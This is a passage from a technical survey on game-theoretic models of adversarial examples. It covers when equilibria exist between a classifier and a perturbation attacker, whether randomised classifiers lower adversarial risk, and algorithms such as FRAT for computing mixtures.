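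How realistic the penalty is depends on the attacker. Pinot and colleagues argue that nobody could alter every image that a self-driving car's camera might receive, and that a real attacker would avoid unnecessary changes to save effort or escape detection. This is plausible for an intruder with a limited number of queries, but less so for a developer who runs an attack on every training image, because altering one more image takes almost no extra effort.

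They also considered letting both sides use mixed strategies but left open whether that game has an equilibrium. They could not use Sion's theorem to settle the question without further assumptions, such as compactness. Later work on distributions over classifiers and attacks examined the question.

### Do networks of a fixed size have no equilibrium?

Gao and colleagues motivate the sequential game by stating in their introduction that Nash equilibria do not exist for networks with a fixed structure. Read literally, this claim is false, and they contradict it later in the paper, where they write only that pure equilibria need not exist. They then conclude from Glicksberg's theorem that a mixed equilibrium exists for networks of a fixed size with bounded parameters, a continuous loss and a finite training set. They add that the result extends to a general data distribution if each network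 has exactly one worst attack.

Whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on the game. The only example Gao and colleagues give of a game without one is the abstract two-by-two table, which involves no network. The window game does involve a network, and it has no pure equilibrium either. If training could also widen the window, the network would label every reachable point correctly, and the learner and the attacker would be in a pure equilibrium under the 0-1 loss. Some games with linear classifiers also have pure equilibria.

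A narrower version of the claim does hold, and it follows from the strip argument. In the proof by Pinot and colleagues, the learner responds to the attack by relabelling a strip along the boundary. A network with an adjustable constant added to its output can do this without growing. Lowering the constant by a small amount relabels the points with the smallest positive scores. On a bounded input space, such as a set of images, all those points lie close to the boundary if the change is small enough, and the attacker has already moved the positive inputs away from there. If the constant is already at its lower limit, the learner can raise it instead and relabel a strip on the other side. So if the attacker pays a penalty, both labels occur everywhere and the loss is the 0-1 loss, no network of a fixed size that uses both labels can be part of a pure equilibrium.

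None of this applies directly to the game that Gao and colleagues analyse, which has no penalty, a finite training set and a continuous loss. Their more defensible objection is that the equilibrium guaranteed by Glicksberg's theorem is a pair of distributions, which people who deploy networks do not use in practice. The theorem also gives no method for finding the learner's distribution and no limit on how many different networks it might involve.

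## How do distributions over classifiers and attacks restore an equilibrium?

When the learner chooses a distribution over networks and the attacker chooses a distribution over altered inputs, the expected loss is linear in each player's choice, and the attacker's choices form a convex, compact set. This closes the duality gap for almost any class of networks, including networks of a fixed size, and even for the 0-1 loss. An exact Nash equilibrium also requires a best distribution for the learner, not just a sequence of ever better ones. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved both results in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* for an attacker who faces no penalty, answering most of the question that Pinot and colleagues had left open.

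### Three points on a line

Meunier and colleagues start with a small example. Half of all inputs are negative and are at 0. The other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attack radius is 1. The learner has two classifiers. The left one labels an input positive if it lies below −1/2, and the right one does so if it lies above 1/2. Without an attack, each classifier errs on a quarter of the inputs, because it misses the positive inputs on the far side.

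Under attack, each classifier misclassifies every input, so its adversarial risk is 1. Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the positive inputs to 0, where the classifier predicts "negative", and the negative inputs to −1, where it predicts "positive". The mirror image of this attack works against the right classifier.

Suppose the learner now tosses a fair coin for each query to choose a classifier. The positive inputs are still misclassified, because both classifiers answer "negative" at 0. But the two classifiers never both answer "positive" at the same point, so the attacker has to guess which way to move a negative input, and guesses correctly half the time. The adversarial risk falls to 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

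This is not yet an equilibrium. Moving the positive inputs to 0 is always best for the attacker, so the only open choice is where to send the negative ones. The expected losses are:

| | Negative inputs go left | Negative inputs go right |
|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | 1/2 |
| Right classifier | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the learner tosses a coin to choose its classifier and the attacker always sends the negative inputs right. The attacker can't do better, but the learner can cut the expected loss from 3/4 to 1/2 by always using the left classifier. The attacker would then switch sides, and the players would keep switching in response to each other, as in matching pennies. If the attacker also tosses a coin for each negative input, the expected loss is still 3/4, as when only the learner randomized, but it is now the same for both classifiers and every mixture of them. Neither player can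 then gain by changing its strategy.

If a training set held two negative examples at 0, the attacker could get the same effect without flipping a coin by moving one left and the other right. Only the resulting distribution of altered inputs matters, and the general construction builds on this.

The example depends on the learner having only these two classifiers. A third classifier, which labels an input positive if it lies above 3, labels every input the attacker can reach as negative. It is deterministic, and its adversarial risk is 1/2, lower than the mixture's. So the example proves that mixing can help within a given class of classifiers, but it might not help in a different class.

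### What each player chooses

In the general game, the learner chooses a probability distribution p over the parameters θ. The attacker chooses a new data distribution Q, which it must be able to produce from the original one by moving every input by at most ε and leaving its label alone. Inputs that start at the same point may go to different places. Formally, Q is allowed if there is a joint distribution over pairs of examples, original and altered, in which the originals follow the data distribution, the altered ones follow Q, and every pair has the same label and lies within ε. Such a joint distribution is called a transport plan. The payoff is

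J(p, Q) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with θ drawn from p and (x, y) drawn from Q.

J is linear in each argument, because the loss of a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of their losses. This does not hold when the attacks themselves are averaged. In the three-point example, the average of "move left by 1" and "move right by 1" is "stay at 0", which fools neither classifier. An equal mixture of the two distributions moves half of the inputs left and half right.

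The adversarial risk of a randomised classifier is

R(p) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E over θ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the outer average runs over the data. The maximum sits outside the average over θ, so the attacker knows the probabilities but has to fix the shift before the draw. If the attacker could see the draw, the maximum would move inside, and the risk of the mixture would be the plain average of the risks of its members. That average is never below the risk of the best member, so randomising would gain nothing.

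Meunier and colleagues prove that R(p) equals the largest J(p, Q) over all allowed Q. An attacker who knows the mixture therefore gains nothing by splitting inputs instead of moving each one to a single worst point. This needs proof because choosing a worst point for every input at once might produce a rule so irregular that its average loss is undefined. Pydi and Jog had proposed a similar attacker a year earlier and left the link to adversarial risk open for this reason. Upper semicontinuity of the loss guarantees that the worst points can be chosen so that the average loss is defined.

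The set of allowed distributions is convex. If one transport plan produces Q₁ and another produces Q₂, and neither moves any point farther than ε, then a weighted average of the plans produces the same weighted average of Q₁ and Q₂ and also moves no point farther than ε.

The set is also compact under weak convergence, in which the average of every bounded continuous function converges. The proof has to rule out two ways of failing:

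- Probability might drift off to infinity. But some bounded region holds, say, 99% of the original data, and after any attack the same region enlarged by ε still holds at least 99%. This prevents the drift.
- The limit might break the rules. But if every plan in a sequence moves inputs by at most ε, the limiting plan does too, because the limit "at most ε" includes ε itself.

The earlier rules shift inputs by +ε and −ε on alternating slices, with the slices half as wide each time. They never converge as rules, but they do as distributions, provided the inputs are spread out continuously. In the limit, half of the inputs at each location move up by ε and half move down. A sequence of deterministic attacks can therefore converge to a randomised one, so a set that excludes randomised attacks would not contain all its limits.

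The set used here limits how far each input can move, as adversarial training does. Much of the literature on robustness to changed data instead limits the average distance that inputs move, which lets an attacker move a few of them very far. The theorem also holds for a limit on the average, as long as the resulting set is compact.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a loss that lies between 0 and some bound M and that is upper semicontinuous in the input for each θ. (It must also be measurable, so that the averages exist.) Then

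inf over p of max over Q of J(p, Q) = max over Q of inf over p of J(p, Q),

where "inf" stands for the lowest value the learner can reach or approach. The duality gap is zero, and the attacker always has a best distribution Q*.

The bound M keeps every average finite and allows limits to be taken inside averages. Cross-entropy is unbounded in general, but it is bounded if the weights and inputs are. If each network's loss is upper semicontinuous, then so are the average loss of a mixture and J as a function of Q. J therefore has a maximum over Q, since the attacker's set is compact. The 0-1 loss is bounded, and it is upper semicontinuous if the network's scores are continuous in the input and a tie counts as an error.

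The theorem places almost no conditions on the learner's parameters. The learner may have a finite list of networks, or one architecture with unbounded weights. The distributions over any class of classifiers form a convex set. The proof uses a theorem of Fan that requires compactness and semicontinuity on only one side, and the attacker's side satisfies both conditions. The result was already clear for a finite training set, and Meunier and colleagues extended it to any data distribution.

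An exact equilibrium also requires a learner distribution that attains the infimum. Such a distribution exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ. Continuous surrogate losses with bounded weights meet both conditions.

The attacker's half of the theorem requires ties to count as errors, and under that convention the 0-1 loss is not lower semicontinuous in θ. The theorem therefore guarantees only approximate equilibria for the 0-1 loss, which is the loss people care about most, unless the learner chooses among finitely many networks. In that case the infimum is always attained and the equilibrium is exact.

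In a δ-approximate equilibrium, the attacker plays Q* and the learner plays some p whose adversarial risk R(p) is within δ of the game's value. Neither side can then gain more than δ by deviating, because J(p, Q*) lies between the value and R(p).

The following example has approximate equilibria but no exact one. The only input is 1, with a positive label, and the attack radius is 1/2. The classifier gives an input x the score s = wx, and the loss 1/(1 + e^s) is continuous and never exceeds 1. For any positive w, the attacker moves the input to 1/2, which makes the loss 1/(1 + e^(w/2)). This approaches 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so the game's value is 0, and whatever the learner plays, a larger w does better. At w = 10 the loss is about 0.007, which gives a 0.01-approximate equilibrium. If w must lie between −10 and 10, w = 10 is optimal and the equilibrium is exact.

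Meunier and colleagues do not penalize the attacker, but their proof carries over to the penalties of Pinot and colleagues. If the attacker chooses the transport plan itself, the share of inputs moved and the average distance moved are both averages over the plan, so the payoff stays linear in the plan after subtracting either penalty. It also stays upper semicontinuous. The penalized game therefore has a value in mixed strategies too, and approximate equilibria exist even where no pure equilibrium does.

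### Why the order of play no longer matters

Write v for the common value. A learner who commits to a best distribution and publishes it loses at most v, whatever the attacker does with the information. An attacker who commits to Q* and publishes it inflicts at least v, whatever the learner does. Going first costs neither side anything, so knowing the opponent's distribution is worth nothing. (If the learner has no best distribution, it can still get as close to v as it likes.)

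An attacker who knows only the class of networks and the data can therefore, in principle, do as much damage as one who knows the learner's optimal mixture. In the three-point example, the damage is 3/4 in both cases.

The learner still has to keep each draw secret, but not the probabilities. Strategic classification, a related problem in which people change their own features to get a favourable decision such as a loan, illustrates the difference. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) recommends committing to a distribution over classifiers. The best distribution never has a higher risk than the best single classifier, since a single classifier is a special case of a distribution. In the paper's experiments, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when changing features was moderately difficult. Hiding a fixed classifier stopped helping once people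 pooled their observations, because these can reveal the classifier. The mixtures kept their advantage, because pooled observations can reveal the probabilities but not the next draw.

The order of play still matters when the learner commits to a single network. If the attacker commits to Q first, the learner has no need to mix, so the max-min value with single networks is still v, as long as the attacker can choose any allowed Q. If the learner commits first, the attacker can tailor Q to that network, so the min-max value can be higher. The difference between these values, the duality gap, is exactly the amount by which randomising lowers the adversarial risk. Randomising therefore helps a class of networks exactly when the order of play matters for it. In the three-point example, the gap is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

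Even when the values are equal, a best reply can be unsafe. Against the attacker's coin toss, the left classifier alone and the learner's coin toss both have a loss of 3/4. But if the attacker finds out which strategy the learner is using and responds to it, the left classifier's loss rises to 1, while the coin toss's loss stays at 3/4. Training one network on data from the optimal attack may therefore produce a network that does well on that data but badly against the next attack.

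### A zero gap without a randomised classifier

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) had closed the gap a year earlier by a different method. Its attacker works in the no-box setting, knowing only the class of models the target belongs to and having data like the target's training data. The attacker trains a generator, a network that takes a labelled input and random noise and outputs an altered input within the attack radius. Because of the noise, the generator produces a distribution over altered inputs. The attacker commits to the generator without seeing the target, so it faces the max-min problem.

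The learner in this game picks one classifier. Bose and colleagues prove that the min-max and max-min values are equal if the loss is convex in the classifier's output, the class of classifiers is convex, and the attacker may use any measurable generator. A class is convex if, for any two classifiers in it, it also contains the classifier that averages their outputs. Because the loss is convex, the averaged classifier's loss on any input is at most the average of the two classifiers' losses, which is the expected loss of choosing between them by a coin toss. The learner therefore doesn't need to randomize.

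Linear classifiers on fixed features satisfy the conditions, but networks of a fixed size do not. Bose and colleagues state that their proof does not cover neural networks, but argue that networks can still approximate the equilibrium because large ones can approximate almost any function. They also apply the result to the class of all measurable functions, but they rely on Fan's theorem, which requires the payoff to be semicontinuous in the attack. This holds for continuous classifiers but not necessarily for all measurable ones.

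Requiring convex losses is also a limitation, because the 0-1 loss isn't convex. Meunier and colleagues prove a similar result for losses that are convex in the parameters but consider it of little importance. They cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good surrogate for the 0-1 loss when inputs are under attack, so a classifier that is optimal for the convex loss may be far from optimal in adversarial accuracy.

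For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, Bose and colleagues work out the equilibrium explicitly. The attacker shifts every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score of the true label. This attack is deterministic and moves all inputs with the same label in the same way. The learner's weights solve a logistic regression in which ε times the sum of the absolute weights is subtracted from each example's true-label score. This pair is a pure Nash equilibrium if optimal weights exist and none of them is zero.

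In general, the optimal generator produces data that makes even the best classifier in the class do as badly as possible, so the optimal attack depends on the class. Bose and colleagues illustrate this with a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The best attack slid each crescent as a block against linear classifiers, but pushed the corners of the crescents together against classifiers with polynomial features. A larger class makes the attacker's task harder because the learner has more ways to fit the attacker's data.

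Their practical attack departs from the equilibrium by adding a term that rewards the classifier for doing well on unaltered data. They report that this term is essential for the strongest attacks. The pure max-min problem prepares the attacker for the most robust classifier in the class, but most real targets are trained in the ordinary way.

Gao and colleagues use Glicksberg's theorem to derive a mixed equilibrium in which the attacker randomises over complete lists of altered inputs. Because the loss is an average over the inputs, only the distribution for each input matters, so their game is a special case of the one that Meunier and colleagues had already solved. Meunier's theorem also covers general data distributions and does not need Gao's assumption that each network has a single worst attack.

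| Result | Learner's choice | Conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meunier and colleagues | a distribution over any set of parameters | bounded loss, upper semicontinuous in the input | zero gap, approximate equilibria |
| Meunier and colleagues, exact version | a distribution over compact parameters | the same, and lower semicontinuous in the parameters | an exact mixed equilibrium |
| Bose and colleagues | one classifier from a convex class | convex loss, any measurable generator | zero gap |
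| Gao and colleagues | a distribution over bounded parameters | continuous loss, finite training set | an exact mixed equilibrium |

### Computing the learner's distribution

None of these theorems specifies which distribution the learner should use. Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for the case where the learner already has L fixed networks and needs only their probabilities. For each input, the attacker takes the maximum of functions that are linear in those probabilities, and such a maximum is convex. The learner's problem is therefore convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, however complicated the networks are.

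The first algorithm starts from equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best attack against the current mixture.
2. Measure the loss of each network on the attacked data.
3. Lower each network's probability in proportion to its loss, then move the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

After T rounds, the best mixture found so far has an adversarial risk within

2δ + 2M√L / √T

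of the optimum, where M is the bound on the loss and δ is the error in measuring the networks' losses under the best attack. With four networks and the 0-1 loss, getting the second term down to 0.05 takes 6,400 rounds.

The weak point is finding the best attack, for which the algorithm assumes an oracle, a subroutine that solves the problem almost exactly. Even for linear classifiers, finding the shift that fools as many members of a mixture as possible is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. (The proof sketch needs a small repair. It places the input where all the classifiers tie and counts ties as errors, so leaving the input alone already fools them all. The problem is hard if only strict errors count.)

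The second algorithm avoids the oracle by smoothing the maximum. It subtracts from the attacker's payoff a penalty, with strength α, for concentrating on a few shifts instead of spreading over the whole allowed region. This is entropic regularisation, and it replaces the maximum by a formula:

α log( average over allowed shifts of exp( expected loss / α ) ).

As α shrinks, the largest losses dominate the average and the formula approaches the maximum loss. The learner estimates the average from m random shifts per input. The problem becomes smooth as well as convex, so standard methods solve it quickly.

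Lowering α reduces the error from smoothing but raises the bound on the sampling error. Smoothing adds an error of at most 2α|log C| + β, where C is a lower bound on the share of the allowed region whose shifts come within β of the worst one. The bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α), which is about 22,000 when M = 1 and α = 0.1. Since sampling error falls with the square root of m, offsetting that factor would take hundreds of millions of samples per input. In images, which have thousands of coordinates, nearly worst shifts also make up a tiny share of the region, so uniform sampling would hardly ever find one. Meunier and colleagues instead used the results of short gradient attacks for images, which their bounds do not cover.

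They tested the algorithms on a two-dimensional version of the three-point example, with a cloud of negative inputs at the centre and clouds of positive inputs three units to either side. The learner had ten randomly generated linear classifiers. The best mixture was strictly more robust than the best single classifier once the attack radius exceeded 2. Both algorithms converged, and the smoothed algorithm's solution approached the other's as α went to 0.

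Fixed networks limit how well any mixture of them can perform. To train the networks as well, Meunier and colleagues propose a heuristic that alternates between training them on attacks against the current mixture and adjusting their probabilities. The loss is not convex in the network weights, so the guarantees no longer apply.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, tried to close this gap with FRAT (fully randomised adversarial training). FRAT keeps a small set of networks, each with a probability. In each round, every network takes a gradient step to lower its loss on the current attacked inputs. The algorithm then multiplies each network's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its loss, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The attacker draws new inputs at random, favouring those with a high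 loss against the average of all mixtures so far. It makes these draws by running projected gradient descent with random noise added at each step, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack. The learner's final strategy is also an average over rounds, because the latest mixture can keep cycling while the average settles.

Xie and colleagues prove that the distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the running time. The proof concerns an idealised version that runs in continuous time and replaces the handful of networks with a whole distribution, which must initially cover the entire parameter space. The 1/T rate also requires the speed at which the networks' weights change to fall as 1/T², so the total movement of the weights over the run shrinks towards zero as T grows. The learner in the theorem therefore reaches equilibrium almost entirely by reweighting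 networks that were good from the start, rather than by training them. A mixture of a few networks with millions of weights each cannot cover the parameter space, so it has to rely on training.

In a test with linear classifiers on 100 points in the plane, the method still had the lowest loss under attack of the six that Xie and colleagues compared, by a wide margin at large attack radii. The two algorithms with fixed classifiers did worst, behind even adversarial training of a single classifier, and their results varied a lot with the 20 random classifiers they started from.

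*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) simplifies the problem by discretising the game of Meunier and colleagues and solving the approximate version. This avoids a search over all networks and all attacks, but the resulting equilibrium is stable only against the strategies included in the discretised game. An attacker who finds a shift outside that set may still do better.

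## Can an equilibrium exist without randomised classifiers?

With two labels, an equilibrium can exist without randomised classifiers if the learner can choose from a rich enough class. The best deterministic classifier then does as well as any mixture, and it forms a pure Nash equilibrium with an optimal attack. With three or more labels, randomising can help even if the learner can use any function. With networks of a fixed size, a pure equilibrium is not guaranteed in either case, although one larger network can sometimes replace a mixture of small ones.

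### Replacing a coin toss with a threshold

In the three-point example, giving every input the same label had an adversarial risk of 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the coin toss between two classifiers. No classifier, randomised or not, can do better, because the attacker can move all the positive inputs to 0, where the negative inputs already are, and any answer at 0 is then wrong half the time. The classifier that always answers "positive" therefore forms a pure equilibrium with this attack.

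*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that, with two labels and the 0-1 loss, for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is at least as low.

To see why, let h(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "positive" at x. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers "positive" wherever h(x) is above t.

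- For a positive input, let m be the lowest value of h within the attacker's reach. The randomised classifier errs there with probability 1 − m. The deterministic one errs if t is at least m, which is true for a share 1 − m of all thresholds.
- For a negative input, let M be the highest value of h within reach. The randomised classifier errs with probability M, and the deterministic one errs for a share M of all thresholds.

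The adversarial risk of the randomised classifier is therefore the average of the deterministic classifiers' risks over all thresholds, so at least one deterministic classifier has a risk no higher than that average.

Thresholding a coin toss between two networks can give only two deterministic classifiers. Thresholds below 1/2 give the one that answers "positive" wherever either network does, and higher thresholds give the one that answers "positive" only where both do. In the three-point example, their risks are 1 and 1/2, which average to the coin toss's 3/4. In the window game, the coin toss between two overlapping windows had a risk of 1/2. The classifier that answers "positive" in either window has a risk of 0, and the one that answers "positive" only where the windows overlap has a risk of 1.

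The window game also shows the limit of the theorem, because the better classifier is a window of width 2.2 and the learner was only allowed windows of width 1.2. An example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues shows the same limit for linear classifiers. Half the data is at one positive point, and a sixth is at each of three negative points. No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/3, but choosing between two of them by a coin toss gives a risk of 1/4. By the threshold argument, some deterministic combination of the two has a risk of at most 1/4. A deterministic classifier's risk on this data is always a multiple of 1/6, so the combination's risk is at most 1/6, but the combination isn't linear.

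Call the set of inputs that a classifier labels positive its positive region. If every union or intersection of positive regions from a class of classifiers is also the positive region of some classifier in the class, then the best deterministic classifier is as good as the best mixture. Networks of a fixed size don't generally have this property, because combining two of them takes a larger network.

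For classes that lack it, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues worked out exactly how much a mixture gains. They define the matching penny gap at each input as the share of networks in the mixture that the attacker could fool by attacking each separately, minus the largest share it could fool with a single shift. The adversarial risk of the mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the average of this gap over the data. In the three-point example, both members have a risk of 1. The gap is 1/2 on the negative inputs and 0 on the positive ones, so its average is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is again 3/4.

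A mixture beats the best single classifier in the class only if this average gap exceeds what the learner loses by sometimes using worse ones. The classifiers in the mixture must therefore fail under different shifts.

### Pure equilibria over measurable functions

The threshold argument shows that mixing is unnecessary, but not that a best deterministic classifier exists. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves that one exists for two labels and the 0-1 loss. In the paper's game, the learner chooses which region of input space to label positive, and no architecture limits that region's shape. The attacker chooses an altered data distribution, as in the mixed game.

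Pydi and Jog first had to settle when the adversarial risk is defined. A negative input is vulnerable if it lies within ε of the region classified as positive, so the risk involves the probability of that region enlarged by ε. Only measurable sets have probabilities. The standard choice of measurable sets is the Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. They show that for every ε > 0, some Borel region has an ε-enlargement that isn't Borel.

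There are two ways round this problem. The enlargement of a Borel region is always universally measurable, so every probability distribution extends to it uniquely. In ordinary d-dimensional space, we can also use the larger family of Lebesgue-measurable sets, which are the sets with a well-defined volume. Enlarging such a set by a closed ball gives another Lebesgue-measurable set, because the edge of the enlarged set has zero volume. The problem matters for existence proofs, where the best classifier might be much less regular than a network, but it does not affect networks with continuous scores.

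Pydi and Jog prove that, with Lebesgue-measurable regions, distances measured by a norm and any label frequencies, the min-max and max-min values are equal and each side has a choice that attains them. Their theorem as stated covers every data distribution, but *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) restates an earlier version with the condition that both classes have probability densities. Some such condition is needed because, if the data lie on a line in the plane, every subset of the line has zero area and is therefore Lebesgue measurable, but some of those subsets have no well-defined probability. With densities, the attacker doesn't need to randomise either, because a fixed rule for moving inputs produces the optimal distributions.

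The proof rests on an inequality between regions. For two regions A and B, let R(A) be the adversarial risk of answering "positive" exactly in A. Then

R(A ∪ B) + R(A ∩ B) ≤ R(A) + R(B).

Enlarging a union gives the union of the enlargements. Enlarging an intersection gives a subset, possibly a much smaller one, of the intersection of the enlargements. Replacing two regions with their union and intersection therefore never raises the total risk. In the three-point example, the total falls from 2 to 3/2.

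Pydi and Jog also give a formula for the equilibrium risk when the labels are equally common. It depends on the largest share of the positive data that can be paired with negative data no more than 2ε away. The attacker can move both inputs in a pair to a common point, where every classifier must get one of them wrong. The adversarial risk is therefore at least half the share of the data that can be paired, and the theorem implies that a deterministic classifier can achieve this bound. In the three-point example, every positive input is within 2 of a negative one, so all the data can be paired and the risk is 1/2.

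Pydi and Jog extend the equality of values to more general spaces in which any two points have a midpoint. In these spaces the learner chooses among Borel regions, and the theorem guarantees only approximate pure equilibria. Their game does not penalise the attacker, as the game of Pinot and colleagues does, and Pydi and Jog attribute the contrast with Pinot and colleagues' non-existence theorem to this difference.

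Frank and Niles-Weed proved the corresponding results for surrogate losses. There are again two labels, and the learner chooses a score function, which can be any Borel function. The loss at score s is φ(s) for a positive input and φ(−s) for a negative one. They assume that φ is non-negative, never increases, is lower semicontinuous and approaches 0 as its argument grows, but it doesn't have to be convex or continuous. The data distribution can be any finite Borel measure, with or without a density.

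Under these assumptions the duality gap is zero, and both an optimal score function and an optimal attack exist. However, scores may be infinite, since under a loss such as e^(−s) an input that is certain to be positive has no best finite score.

They also show that every optimal attack is a best reply to every optimal score function. They suggest this could explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since the attack depends on the data and not on the particular network. The explanation is plausible for networks close to the optimum, but the theorem doesn't cover networks that fall well short of it, as most ordinarily trained ones do.

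Their surrogate theorem also yields a pure equilibrium for the 0-1 loss. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) applies it to a ramp-shaped loss, which is 1 for scores on the wrong side of 0, falls linearly to 0 as the score rises to some ρ > 0, and is 0 beyond that. Let v be the value of the game with this loss. Against any fixed attack, the learner's lowest possible ramp loss equals its lowest possible 0-1 loss, so the optimal attack inflicts a 0-1 loss of at least v on every classifier. The optimal score function has an adversarial ramp loss of v, and its adversarial 0-1 loss is at most v because the ramp is never below the 0-1 loss. The optimal attack and this score function therefore form a pure equilibrium for the 0-1 loss too, without any assumption about densities.

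| Result for two labels | Learner's choice | Loss | Data | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog, d-dimensional space | any Lebesgue-measurable region | 0-1 | densities, as Frank and Niles-Weed restate it | an exact pure equilibrium |
| Pydi and Jog, spaces with midpoints | any Borel region | 0-1 | any distribution | approximate pure equilibria |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | any Borel function, infinite scores allowed | non-negative, non-increasing, lower semicontinuous, approaching 0 | any finite Borel measure | an exact pure equilibrium |
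| *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* | any Borel function | 0-1 | any finite Borel measure | an exact pure equilibrium |

These optimal classifiers need not differ much from the best classifier for unaltered data. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the two decision boundaries. It requires each move to be strictly shorter than ε, which makes every enlarged region open and so avoids the measurability problem. If the data have well-behaved densities, the boundaries lie within a constant times √ε of each other in any bounded region, or a constant times ε if the original boundary is smooth enough. An earlier bound was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is nearly useless for images because d is in the thousands. For finite training sets, however, the number of samples the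 new result requires still grows exponentially with d.

### Three labels at the corners of a triangle

The threshold argument fails with three labels because a single number no longer describes the classifier's answer at each point. A small example shows that its conclusion also fails.

Suppose a third of the data lies at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and each corner has its own label, A, B or C. The attack radius is 1.05 in straight-line distance. The midpoint of each side is 1 away from the corners at its ends, so the attacker can move inputs from any two corners to a common point. No point is within reach of all three corners, because even the centre is about 1.155 from each.

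A deterministic classifier protects a corner only if it gives that corner's label everywhere within the attack radius. It can't do this for two corners, because the discs of that radius around them overlap and each point in the overlap gets only one label. It therefore protects at most one corner, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3, which a classifier that always answers "A" achieves.

Two classifiers can resolve the overlaps in opposite ways. The first answers A between A and B, B between B and C, and C between C and A. The second gives the other label in each overlap. Outside the overlaps, both give the label of the nearest corner. Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, because every corner has one overlap where the classifier gives the wrong label for it. But if the learner tosses a coin to choose between them, the label in each overlap is right half the time for either corner,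 and the adversarial risk falls to 1/2.

The attacker can prevent any further improvement by sending half the inputs at each corner to one neighbouring midpoint and half to the other. Each midpoint then holds equal amounts of two labels, so every classifier, randomised or not, errs on half the data. The coin toss and this attack form a mixed equilibrium with value 1/2.

The attacker has to split the inputs to do this. If it moves all inputs at a corner together, it can bring only two corners to the same point, and a learner who knows the attack then misclassifies 1/3 of the data. With pure strategies on both sides, the max-min value is therefore 1/3 and the min-max value is 2/3.

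Randomising helps only in a narrow range of attack radii, between 1 and about 1.155. Below 1, no discs overlap and a deterministic classifier makes no errors. From about 1.155, the attacker can move every point to the centre, and the risk is 2/3 whether or not the learner randomises.

### Which data leave room for randomising

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) turned this reasoning into a general method for data with finitely many points. For each point i, let q_i be the probability that the classifier is right under the worst attack on that point. If the attacker can move several points with different labels to the same place, their q_i add up to at most 1, because the probabilities the classifier gives those labels there add up to at most 1. The learner maximises the sum of the q_i, weighted by the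 probability of each point, subject to all such limits. The optimal adversarial risk is one minus this maximum.

A randomised classifier can choose any q_i from 0 to 1, which makes this a linear programme that computers solve efficiently. A deterministic classifier must choose 0 or 1 for each point, which turns the problem into set packing. In the triangle, any two of the q_i can add up to at most 1, so the best deterministic choice is 1, 0, 0 and the best randomised choice is 1/2, 1/2, 1/2.

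The limits come from a structure called a conflict hypergraph, which records every group of differently labelled points that the attacker can bring together. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) introduced it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomising can lower the optimal risk only if the structure contains at least one of three patterns:

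- a ring of more than three points in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours
- the reverse of such a ring, in which each point conflicts with every other point except its two neighbours
- a group of points that conflict in pairs but have no common point within reach, as in the triangle.

In one example, five equally common points with five different labels form a ring. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, so its risk is at least 3/5, while the best randomised classifier has a risk of 1/2. The patterns are necessary for randomising to help, but not sufficient. In a ring of four, a deterministic classifier can protect two opposite points, and randomising adds nothing.

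The same analysis gives a second explanation of the two-label case. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) points out that with two labels, conflicts occur only between a positive and a negative point, so the graph of conflicts is bipartite. In such a graph, some choice of zeros and ones always does as well as the best fractions.

The advantage can be large when there are many labels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct data for which randomising lowers the optimal risk by nearly 1/2. Extending the triangle to more dimensions shows how. Suppose ten points with ten different labels are all at distance 2 from one another, and the radius is still 1.05. Every two points conflict, but no three conflict at the same input. The best deterministic classifier can protect only one of the ten points, so its risk is 0.9, while a randomised classifier can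 achieve 0.5.

The triangle example doesn't show how often real data have this structure. Attacks are usually limited by the largest change to any coordinate, so the attacker can reach a box around each input instead of a disc. If every pair of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a point, so the triangle can't occur. Rings of five boxes can still occur, and in enough dimensions boxes can overlap in any pairwise pattern, so large gaps remain possible.

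### Existence results for many labels

Several recent papers prove that optimal robust classifiers exist for any number of labels. These results are consistent with the triangle because they allow soft classifiers, which assign a probability to each label at each input. The papers extend the 0-1 loss to soft classifiers as one minus the probability of the true label. This equals the error rate of a classifier that draws its label from those probabilities, so the results still rely on randomisation. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) describes the set of all soft classifiers as a convexification of the original set of classifiers.

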